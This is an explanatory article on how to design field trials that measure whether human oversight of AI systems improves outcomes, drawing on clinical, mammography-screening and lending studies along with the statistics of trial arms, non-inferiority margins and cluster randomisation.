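# Field trials of human oversight of deployed AI systems: how to design them and what they show

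## What does a field trial of human oversight compare?

A field trial of human oversight is an experiment on people who check an AI system's work as part of their ordinary jobs. Researchers run one to find out whether the people and the system together get better results than either would alone. Many laws and company policies put a person in charge of such checks, and trials in clinics, courtrooms, call centres and software teams have begun to measure what the checks achieve.

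NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one such check at a clinic in Nairobi. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer (a mid-level practitioner who treats patients independently), thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on the computer with a message to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened to his heart, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

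The yellow box came from AI Consult, a tool in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads a clinician's notes during the visit. Green means all is well, yellow offers guidance on a small problem, and red warns of a critical one. Njeri could have ignored the box, so she is the *overseer*, the person who can accept, change or stop what an AI system proposes or does. The boy is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about.

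A *configuration* is a specific division of work between people and an AI system, including who sees what and who decides. Even a small change to this division creates a new configuration. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an earlier version of AI Consult that gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. The version in Njeri's clinic comments without being asked, so there is no reason to expect the same results from both.

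A field trial can compare three kinds of configuration. In Njeri's clinic, *human-alone* means an officer using the ordinary electronic record, and *human-with-AI* means the same officer with the coloured boxes added. *AI-alone* would mean carrying out whatever GPT-4o recommended, with no officer able to overrule it.

### Arms, controls and potential outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Each group is an *arm*, defined by the configuration it receives. The arm without the tool is the *control*, the standard of comparison. The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it can show whether the tool helps officers but not whether the officers add anything to the tool.

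Njeri told NPR that without the alert the child would have gone home. That is a guess about a visit that never happened, and every claim that an AI helped contains a guess of this kind. Statisticians write it down with *potential outcomes*: what would happen to a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone took that decision. In the notation of Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, $Z_i = 1$ if the overseer of case $i$ sees the AI's advice and $Z_i = 0$ if not. The decision with advice is $D_i(1)$, the decision without it is $D_i(0)$, and $Y_i(d)$ is the outcome if the decision is $d$. The effect of the advice on case $i$ is then

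$$Y_i(D_i(1)) - Y_i(D_i(0)).$$

For the boy, $D_i(1)$ was a referral and $D_i(0)$ was, by Njeri's account, a trip home. Nobody can observe both terms for the same child, but we can still estimate the average effect through *random assignment*, in which chance decides which cases or clinicians get each configuration. If chance alone decides who gets advice, the mix of cases in the two arms differs only by luck, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect.

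Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the notation to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding on bail received a computed risk assessment for a random subset of hearings. Their method needs one further condition: the advice may reach the outcome only through the decision. A judge who told defendants about their scores would break it, since a defendant might behave differently on hearing the news. (Courts add another difficulty, selective labels, in which the decision determines whether anyone ever observes the outcome needed to judge it.)

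Running the arms of a trial at the same time exposes them to the same outside changes, and random assignment keeps clinicians' preferences from affecting the comparison. If a clinic instead switched the tool on in April and compared May with March, it couldn't separate the tool's effect from other changes, such as a rise in malaria with the rains, new staff or a drug shortage at the pharmacy. Comparing clinicians who chose the tool with those who declined it would also be unreliable, because keen adopters may have been better or worse clinicians to begin with.

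Chance can still leave the arms uneven, especially when researchers assign a hundred clinicians rather than ten thousand patients. In the Kenyan trial, a single clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 8.6% of those in the control arm. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it, a slightly higher rate with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The uneven spread of patients probably explains the reversal, and the interval still includes no effect. Random assignment ensures that such imbalances come from chance, which statistical methods can allow for.

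### Why the combination can do worse

It is natural to assume that a person plus an AI must beat the AI, since the person can catch its mistakes. But the person can also "correct" things that were right. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share $e$ of cases. The overseer turns a share $c$ of the wrong outputs into right decisions, and a share $s$ of the right outputs into wrong ones. The combined error rate is

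$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s,$$

which is lower than $e$ only if $ec > (1-e)s$. Take an AI that errs on 10% of cases and an overseer who spoils 5% of its good outputs. The overseer must then catch more than 45% of the errors just to come out ahead. If the AI errs on only 2% of cases, the same overseer makes matters worse even by catching every single error. (This counts all errors as equally bad. An overseer who spoils trivial decisions and rescues grave ones may be well worth having.)

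People working with an AI can do better or worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses a study in which participants had an AI's help with several classification tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The people who were good at the task seem to have known when to trust their own judgment.

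Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Humans with AI scored 0.64 higher than humans alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of human-alone and AI-alone did better in the same experiment. The hotel-and-bird pattern held across the whole set. The combination scored 0.46 higher than the better of the two where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower where the AI was better.

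That baseline is demanding. An organisation learns which of the two is better only after measuring both, and picking the higher of two noisy scores slightly overstates the baseline's performance. The experiments also leave many possible designs untested. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, and only three experiments divided the parts of a task between the person and the AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory configurations may not resemble those used in practice.

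The systems in that analysis were mostly classifiers from before the spread of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team had AI agents search, read and pool newer experiments, all of them on generative systems. This gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set, and the averages showed the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 and lost to whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on just 171 comparisons, because more than nine in ten had no score for the AI alone. The team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so individual entries may well contain errors.

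*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to showing what goes wrong inside a single decision than an average over hundreds of experiments can. In the study, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. Most of the radiologists worked through all four conditions in random order on different patients, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgments across conditions. Many lung and heart findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

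The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the human readings would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but the radiologists' accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history improved their accuracy modestly, cutting the average distance from the specialists' answer by 4%.

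The zero average hid gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a reader forms a belief:

$$\text{log-odds of disease} = b \cdot (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \cdot (\text{log-odds from own reading}).$$

A perfect reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and counts the AI's output as evidence only to the extent that it adds to their own reading. The radiologists departed from this in two ways. First, they gave the AI too little weight relative to themselves ($b < d$), the reverse of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an AI's output even when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this error on its own still leaves a reader better off with the AI than without it. Second, the radiologists treated the AI's output as independent evidence,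 although both had looked at the same image. If a faint shadow had already raised a radiologist's suspicion, the AI's response to that same shadow raised it again. This double counting can turn a correct judgement into a wrong one.

They then worked out who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behave and what their time costs. Most cases were best decided by the AI alone or by a radiologist who never saw the AI's prediction, and few by a radiologist with the AI's help. Without the radiologists' mistakes in reasoning, many more cases would go to radiologists with the AI's help. The experiment does not show whether training or long practice could correct those mistakes.

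### What the field adds

Agarwal and colleagues' participants performed about as well as the radiologists who had first read the same X-rays in hospital. Most laboratory studies can't show this, but no patient's treatment depended on the participants' answers. Benchmarks, which score an AI on a fixed set of problems, are even further from practice. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated the answers that five language models and Kenyan clinicians gave to 507 written scenarios. This compares humans alone with AI alone, so no clinician has to decide how to respond to the AI's output.

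Two AI agents with nearly the same benchmark score can need different amounts of human checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on audits of patient records and calculated what share of each agent's audits a clinician would have to review for the agent and clinician together to reach 76% reliability. Two agents with accuracies of 72.8% and 72.5% needed review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively. The amount of review depends on how well an agent's stated confidence distinguishes its mistakes from its correct answers, which accuracy does not measure. However, the calculation assumes how well the human reviewer performs, so it does not show whether a tired clinician would catch as many mistakes.

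The team in Njeri's clinic may see five or six patients an hour, and the AI's errors are uncommon. In the Kenyan trial, expert reviewers examined 1,000 of the tool's red-alert outputs and judged 42 of them, about one in 24, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time. People who rarely see a bad output may check quite differently from people who see them that often, and only a trial under working conditions can measure the difference.

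The officers followed the advice in those alerts fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, a pattern that would have been hard to predict from a laboratory study. The reviewers considered the officer's choice clinically justified in only 28.4%. On this evidence, the larger problem was that busy officers did not fully follow good advice. Agweyu and colleagues offered no incentive and applied no pressure to use the tool, because they wanted to know its effect in routine care.

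A field trial can also measure whether patients do better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same network of clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, as judged by physicians who reviewed the records. In the randomised trial, reviewers also found the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate more often in the AI arm. There is good evidence that the AI improved the paperwork and the plans, but not yet that it improved health. Treatment failures were too rare in the trial, at about 2% in each arm, to establish that patients did better. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

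Field trials can also show how effects change over time, though they are often short. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for just under three months, which was long enough for the novelty to fade somewhat but too short to show how an officer's own skills change over years.

### What the law asks, and Green's objection

Legislators have mostly not waited for such evidence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses where people's safety or rights are at stake. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some remote biometric identification, at least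 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't set a minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, or require comparing the overseen system with a human or the AI working alone.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start them on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

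*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known case against relying on rules of this kind. It examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a rule that officials can satisfy by approving the machine's outputs without checking them. Others stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green objects that most research finds people unable to do what these documents ask, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Requiring oversight then creates a "false sense of security" that makes a doubtful algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and it provides someone to blame when the algorithm fails. For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong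 man on a faulty facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the software.

Much of Green's evidence comes from laboratory experiments and older systems, and Green grants that better training and design might improve oversight, though by how much is unknown. Vaccaro and colleagues' results also suggest that Green's verdict is too sweeping where people are better at the task than the AI. Green's remedy is still sound if so, because it puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. It would also have to continue monitoring after adoption. No trial can settle Green's objection that some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even with perfect overseers. In Green's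 view, evidence that the oversight works would only make these uses harder to oppose.

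## Which arms does a trial need to show that people and AI together beat either alone?

An agency that took up Green's proposal would have to show by experiment that people improve on the algorithm they oversee. The most direct way is a trial that randomly assigns each case to people alone, the AI alone or the two together, and scores all three arms on the same outcome. Let $H$, $A$ and $C$ be the average scores of these arms, respectively, with higher scores better. Then $C - H$ is what the AI adds to the people, $C - A$ is what the people add to the AI, and $A - H$ is what an organisation would gain or lose by replacing the people with the AI. A trial with only two of the arms can estimate only one of these differences.

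### Two tests, both of which must succeed

The claim that people and AI together beat either alone is true only if the combination outperforms both people alone and the AI alone. In the hotel-review experiment, people with the AI beat people alone but lost to the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists with the AI's predictions were no more accurate on average than radiologists without them.

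Researchers therefore need two significance tests, one against people alone and one against the AI alone, and can claim success only if both are positive. Each test can use the usual threshold, although running several tests normally calls for a stricter one because each is another chance of a lucky result. If the combination is really no better than the AI alone, a false claim of success still requires a lucky result in the test against the AI, however well the combination does against people alone.

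Requiring both tests to succeed lowers the trial's power, the chance that it detects an effect that is really there. If each test has 80% power and the three arms are of equal size, the chance that both succeed is only about 69%. It would be 64% if the tests were independent, but they share the combination arm, so a chance high result in that arm helps both. The test against the AI will often be harder to pass. When the AI is already good, people have few errors left to catch, so $C - A$ is small and takes many cases to detect.

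An AI-alone arm may also be illegal or too dangerous to run. Lenders have found it easier to run one, since their mistakes mostly cost money. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to lend. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment estimates $A - H$. It doesn't settle whether to keep people involved, because no underwriter worked with the algorithm and $C$ could be higher than both $A$ and $H$.

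### Designs with an arm missing

Where a person must make the decision, researchers can still compare people with and without the AI. In the human-alone arm, they can record the AI's recommendations without showing them to anyone, which is called *silent running*. Comparing the two arms gives $C - H$. The hidden recommendations show how often, and on which cases, unaided people decide differently from the AI. They also show how accurate the AI would have been, provided that the correct answer can be learned whatever the decision.

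Often nobody carries out the decisions the AI recommended, so $A$, the result of the AI alone, has to be estimated, whether or not the recommendations were hidden. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. To work out what the officers added, it estimated the profit the lender would have made by following the AI. A discussant's slides from ABFER (2026), an Asian finance research network, list the assumptions behind that estimate. The discussant was most troubled by the assumption that a borrower is equally likely to default under the AI's terms and the officer's, even when the size, length and interest rate of the loan differ. The objection seems right, because a firm that fails to repay a large loan might well have repaid a small one. The Dane County bail trial has a similar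 gap, so its researchers could only put bounds on how the algorithm would have done alone.

It helps to record the person's own view before the AI's advice arrives. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial, scheduled to end in September 2026, that gives an AI assistant to some of a bank's loan officers and logs the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action. With all three, researchers can see whether an officer changed their mind and in which direction. The assignment rule is weaker than it should be because officers get the assistant if their staff number ends in an odd digit, so anyone can predict who will have it.

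*Paired reading* saves resources in a different way, by putting the same case through both configurations. The British mammography trial CADET II tested an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. According to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, women had their mammograms read by two people, by one person with the software, or both ways, in the ratio 1:1:28. The two methods found cancers at almost the same rate, 7.06 per 1,000 women with two readers and 7.02 with one reader and the software. But one reader with the software recalled 3.9% of women for further tests, compared with 3.4% for two readers.

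Pairing, which means testing each arm on the same patients, gives far more precise results for the same number of patients. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist plus an AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250 in the same women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the ratio as 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09. If the same counts had come from two separate groups of women, the interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.24. Pairing narrows the interval because the cancers that both methods find cancel out, so only the cases on which they differ add noise.

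The drawback of reading each mammogram both ways is that nobody can compare what happens to patients later under each method, because a woman gets treated if either reading leads to the discovery of a cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results, and that a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. The trial can therefore fairly compare ways of pooling independent opinions, but it can't show how a radiologist reads a scan after seeing the AI's score, which is where Agarwal and colleagues found the double counting. The AI's own score in such a study is also not quite an AI-alone result, since people at the meeting decided whom to recall.

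Researchers can also keep people in both arms and remove part of their work in one. This lets them compare more human checking with less, but not either with none. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a strategy in which radiologists would not read low-risk mammograms. It reduced their workload by 62.1% for ordinary mammograms and 65.5% for a three-dimensional version. On ordinary mammograms, it increased detection by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 but also raised the recall rate. Because the AI decides alone on the low-risk scans, this comes close to an AI-alone arm, but only for the cases that look easiest.

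### A trial that took away a reader

When the aim is to save human effort, a new configuration can be acceptable even if it is slightly worse than the old one. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether the new configuration is no worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. If $R$ is the rate of bad outcomes under the new configuration divided by the rate under the old, and $\delta$ is the margin, the new configuration passes when the whole confidence interval for $R$ lies below $1 + \delta$. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small trial can miss even a large difference.

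Between April 2021 and December 2022, Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the country's standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading guided by an AI system, Transpara. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could switch on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. They were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false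 alarm.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the result, with the 20% margin that the researchers had set beforehand. The counts of readings, cancers and recalls come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

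| | AI-guided reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

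The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the 1.2 limit, so AI-guided reading passed, and it required 44% fewer readings. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) attributes a 12% reduction to the AI. That figure is the best single estimate, but the data are too uncertain to support the claim.

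The 20% margin was generous compared with what a second reader contributes. Lång and colleagues explain the margin as a balance between the reading work and the number of interval cancers. It allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. They also cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 than single reading. Even if every one of those would otherwise have become an interval cancer, dropping the second reader would add only 0.44 per 1,000, not much more than the margin. Some would instead have been found at the next screening round, so the true figure is probably lower and may fall inside the margin. In a large enough trial, one radiologist with no AI might therefore have met the margin.

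A tighter margin would have been very expensive, though. With $n$ interval cancers in each arm, the standard error of the logarithm of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. If the two configurations are truly equal, 80% power requires about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{[\ln(1+\delta)]^2}.$$

A non-inferiority margin of 20% requires some 470 interval cancers per arm, or about 270,000 women in each at the Swedish rate. A margin of 10% requires nearly a million women per arm. MASAI had roughly 82 interval cancers in one arm and 93 in the other, so an AI-guided procedure exactly as good as double reading would have had only about a one-in-five chance of passing. Lång and colleagues expected at least 80% power from 100,000 women, presumably because they expected the AI to reduce interval cancers.

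The cancers found at screening are the stronger evidence that the AI contributed something. Removing a reader should lower detection, but detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, with no significant rise in false alarms. The gain in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, is harder to interpret. Radiologists in the AI arm found 76 more cancers, but the arm had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The rest may be cancers that would have been found at the next screening or would never have caused harm, and finding either kind raises sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which is somewhat reassuring. Later screening rounds would help show what the extra cancers were.

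### What MASAI leaves open

MASAI compared AI-guided reading with reading by two radiologists, so it provides a good deal of evidence about $C - H$ but no direct evidence about $C - A$. It had no AI-alone arm, and the researchers never ran Transpara silently on the control mammograms.

Earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite give some indication of what an AI-alone arm would have found. In those studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening had the top score of 10. An AI that recalled everyone with that score would find most of the cancers, but it would recall about a tenth of all women. The radiologists recalled about 2%, so they must have decided to send home most of the women with the top score. An AI-alone arm would have tested whether Transpara could make that selection itself, by recalling only its own top 2%.

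MASAI also had no arm with one unaided reader. A hospital could halve its readings without any software by dropping the second reader everywhere, and MASAI can't show how many more interval cancers would follow. Because detection rose, the software probably had some effect, but the trial doesn't show how much of the rise came from the risk scores, the marks or the extra attention to high-risk scans. The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, and the reduction in hours is smaller if radiologists spend longer on scans that nobody else will check.

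The results may not carry over to other screening programmes. The breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

### When customers know that a person was involved

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran the comparison that MASAI lacked. Working with a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans, they trained an AI to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans not used in its training. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, once unaided and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. The adviser made the final decision.

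The advisers' final recommendations on whether to invest differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. On average they were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.23$). Yang and colleagues conclude that having a banker in the loop does not compromise the quality of the advice. That conclusion is too strong for a study with 27 advisers, 24 loans and no margin set in advance for an acceptable loss of accuracy. There is no sign that the advisers improved on the AI.

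The researchers then tested the advice on customers visiting two branches. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and chose once before receiving advice and once after. The researchers randomized whether the advice came from the AI, from a banker working with the AI, or from what looked like a banker alone. The analysis covers 130 customers. On the four loans for which the AI and the banker with the AI gave identical advice, customers followed it 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI and 79.2% of the time when a banker had taken part. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjustment for differences in the advice and the customers.

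Since the advice on those four loans was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. The customers knew that a human was involved, and that knowledge seems to have changed what they did. The arm that the researchers call "Human-only" points the same way. Its customers received the advice that bankers had produced with the AI, but nobody told them about the AI, and they followed it about as often as the customers who knew. (This makes it a test of the label. No customer received advice from an unaided banker, so the experiment had no real human-alone arm.)

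Customers read how accurate the AI was but got no such figure for the banker alone, so the descriptions of the advisers differed in more than whether a person was involved. Yang and colleagues removed this difference in an online experiment where all 100 participants saw identical advice with a stated accuracy of 70%. People again followed the advice more when a banker had taken part, and the researchers attribute this mainly to emotional trust in the adviser.

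Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who heard from a banker and the AI also had payoffs 45% higher than those who heard from the AI alone. That figure comes from a model of the logarithm of the payoff, which gives near-total losses very heavy weight, so the average gain in euros may have been much smaller. The gain also depended on the advice being good. The advice was right for seven of the ten loans, but customers who trust a banker's involvement would follow bad advice more closely too. The banker made the advice more persuasive without making it detectably more accurate, which looks a lot like Green's "false sense of security".

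This means that $C - A$ can combine a change in the decisions with a change in how people respond to them. MASAI avoided this on the patients' side because the women did not know which arm they were in. Where decision subjects must know their arm, researchers can vary the label separately from the advice, as in the online experiment. This is harder to do in live use, where Yang and colleagues considered giving customers the bankers' advice without disclosing that a banker had the final say, but decided against it on ethical grounds.

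### Which kind of human involvement helped with loans

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, report one of the few field experiments that compare people alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together. Human evaluators assessed loan applications with the algorithm's help under four conditions, which varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, and the size of the gain varied across the four conditions.

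In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's rationale made evaluators more selective about when to override its recommendation, though they did not do so much more often. They could notice when the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict each other, and overriding it in those cases was much more likely to improve the decision. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm rejected fewer applicants who would have repaid, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

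When an algorithm is rarely wrong, the arithmetic of combined errors makes selective overrides more important than frequent ones. Lu says that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. That finding is weaker than the comparison between conditions, because the researchers varied the information and the rationale but let the evaluators decide how often to disagree. Evaluators who disagreed a lot may have been worse at the job anyway. ASU News describes loan officers as "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations, but none of the four conditions consisted of telling people to be sceptical.

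*1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, run by two of the same researchers. Evaluators given both a large volume of information and the machine's explanations significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone, but those given only one of the two added nothing to the machine's decisions. According to the researchers, having both prompted evaluators to think again and to connect newly noticed details with others they had overlooked. If the company had tested evaluators with the explanations but not the extra information, it would have concluded, correctly for that setup, that the human check was a waste of money.

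## Should cases, people or sites be assigned at random?

Once researchers have chosen the arms, they must decide whether to randomly assign cases, people or sites to them. In a clinic, the software could randomly show or hide the AI's advice at each visit. Researchers could instead randomize by clinician, so that each clinician has the AI at every visit or at none, or by clinic, so that everyone in the building works the same way. A *cluster* is a group assigned to an arm together, such as all the patients of one clinician or clinic.

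Assigning each case at random gives the most precise comparison from a given number of cases, because every overseer works both with and without the AI and differences in skill between overseers largely cancel out. The Dane County bail trial assigned hearings this way. But overseers remember what the AI has pointed out, even if how much they rely on it doesn't change over time. If the AI reminds an officer to count one feverish child's breaths, the officer may well count the next child's too, even if that child was assigned to be seen without the AI. The trial then underestimates the AI's contribution.

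There is good evidence that officers in Kenya remembered what they learned from the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes an earlier study in the same clinics, before the randomised trial of AI Consult. About half the officers were given the tool, and it ran silently for the rest. At the start, the tool's first response to at least one part of the visit was red in about 45% of visits. Among officers who could see the responses, this share fell to 35% by the end of the study. Among the others it stayed between 45% and 50%. Officers with the tool ended up leaving a red alert unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% for the others, so roughly half of that gap was already there in their first drafts. If the clinics had assigned the tool at random for each visit, officers would have brought those better drafts to the control visits as well.

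Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, compared care plans written with and without AI feedback for the same patient. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics assessed the plans without knowing which were written after the feedback. The registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality*, planned for 500 patients with two sets of notes each. Differences between patients cancel out in this design, but what health workers learn from earlier patients can still improve their unassisted drafts. The design also can't show which plan would have led to better health, because a physician saw each patient and took charge of their care.

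Assigning people at random keeps what each officer learns from their own work within one arm. But officers in different arms can still influence each other when they work near each other, hand over patients or discuss difficult cases. This spread of one arm's treatment into another is called *contamination*. Assigning whole clinics prevents most of it, but a trial then needs many clinics.

### What clustering does to the sample size

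Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, because the officer's skill and habits affect all of them. The *intracluster correlation*, $\rho$, measures how alike outcomes are within a cluster, on a scale where 0 means no more alike than across clusters. Suppose each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ and a cluster contains $m$ patients. The variance of the cluster's average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

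With unrelated patients it would be $\sigma^2/m$. The extra factor, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of unrelated patients that would provide the same precision.

The Kenyan trial analysed 9,347 patients of 103 officers, or about 91 per officer. Take $\rho = 0.02$ as an illustration. The design effect is then $1 + 90 \times 0.02 = 2.8$, so the 9,347 patients carry the information of about 3,340. The same calculation for the other two units gives:

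| Unit assigned | Number of units | Patients per unit | Design effect | Equivalent unrelated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 9,347 | 1 | 1 | 9,347 |
| Clinical officer | 103 | 91 | 2.8 | 3,340 |
| Clinic | 16 | 584 | 12.7 | 740 |

The row for clinics probably understates the equivalent number of patients, since the patients of a whole clinic are usually less alike than those of one officer. Even so, assigning 16 clinics at random would have been a poor choice. Recruiting for longer would hardly have helped, because as $m$ grows, the equivalent number of patients approaches the number of clusters divided by $\rho$. For 16 clinics and $\rho = 0.02$, the limit is 800 patients.

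A trial with a fixed number of clusters may therefore be infeasible however many people each cluster contains (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011, *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*). *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives an example with five clusters in each arm. If $\rho$ is above 0.019, no number of patients will give such a trial 80% power to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

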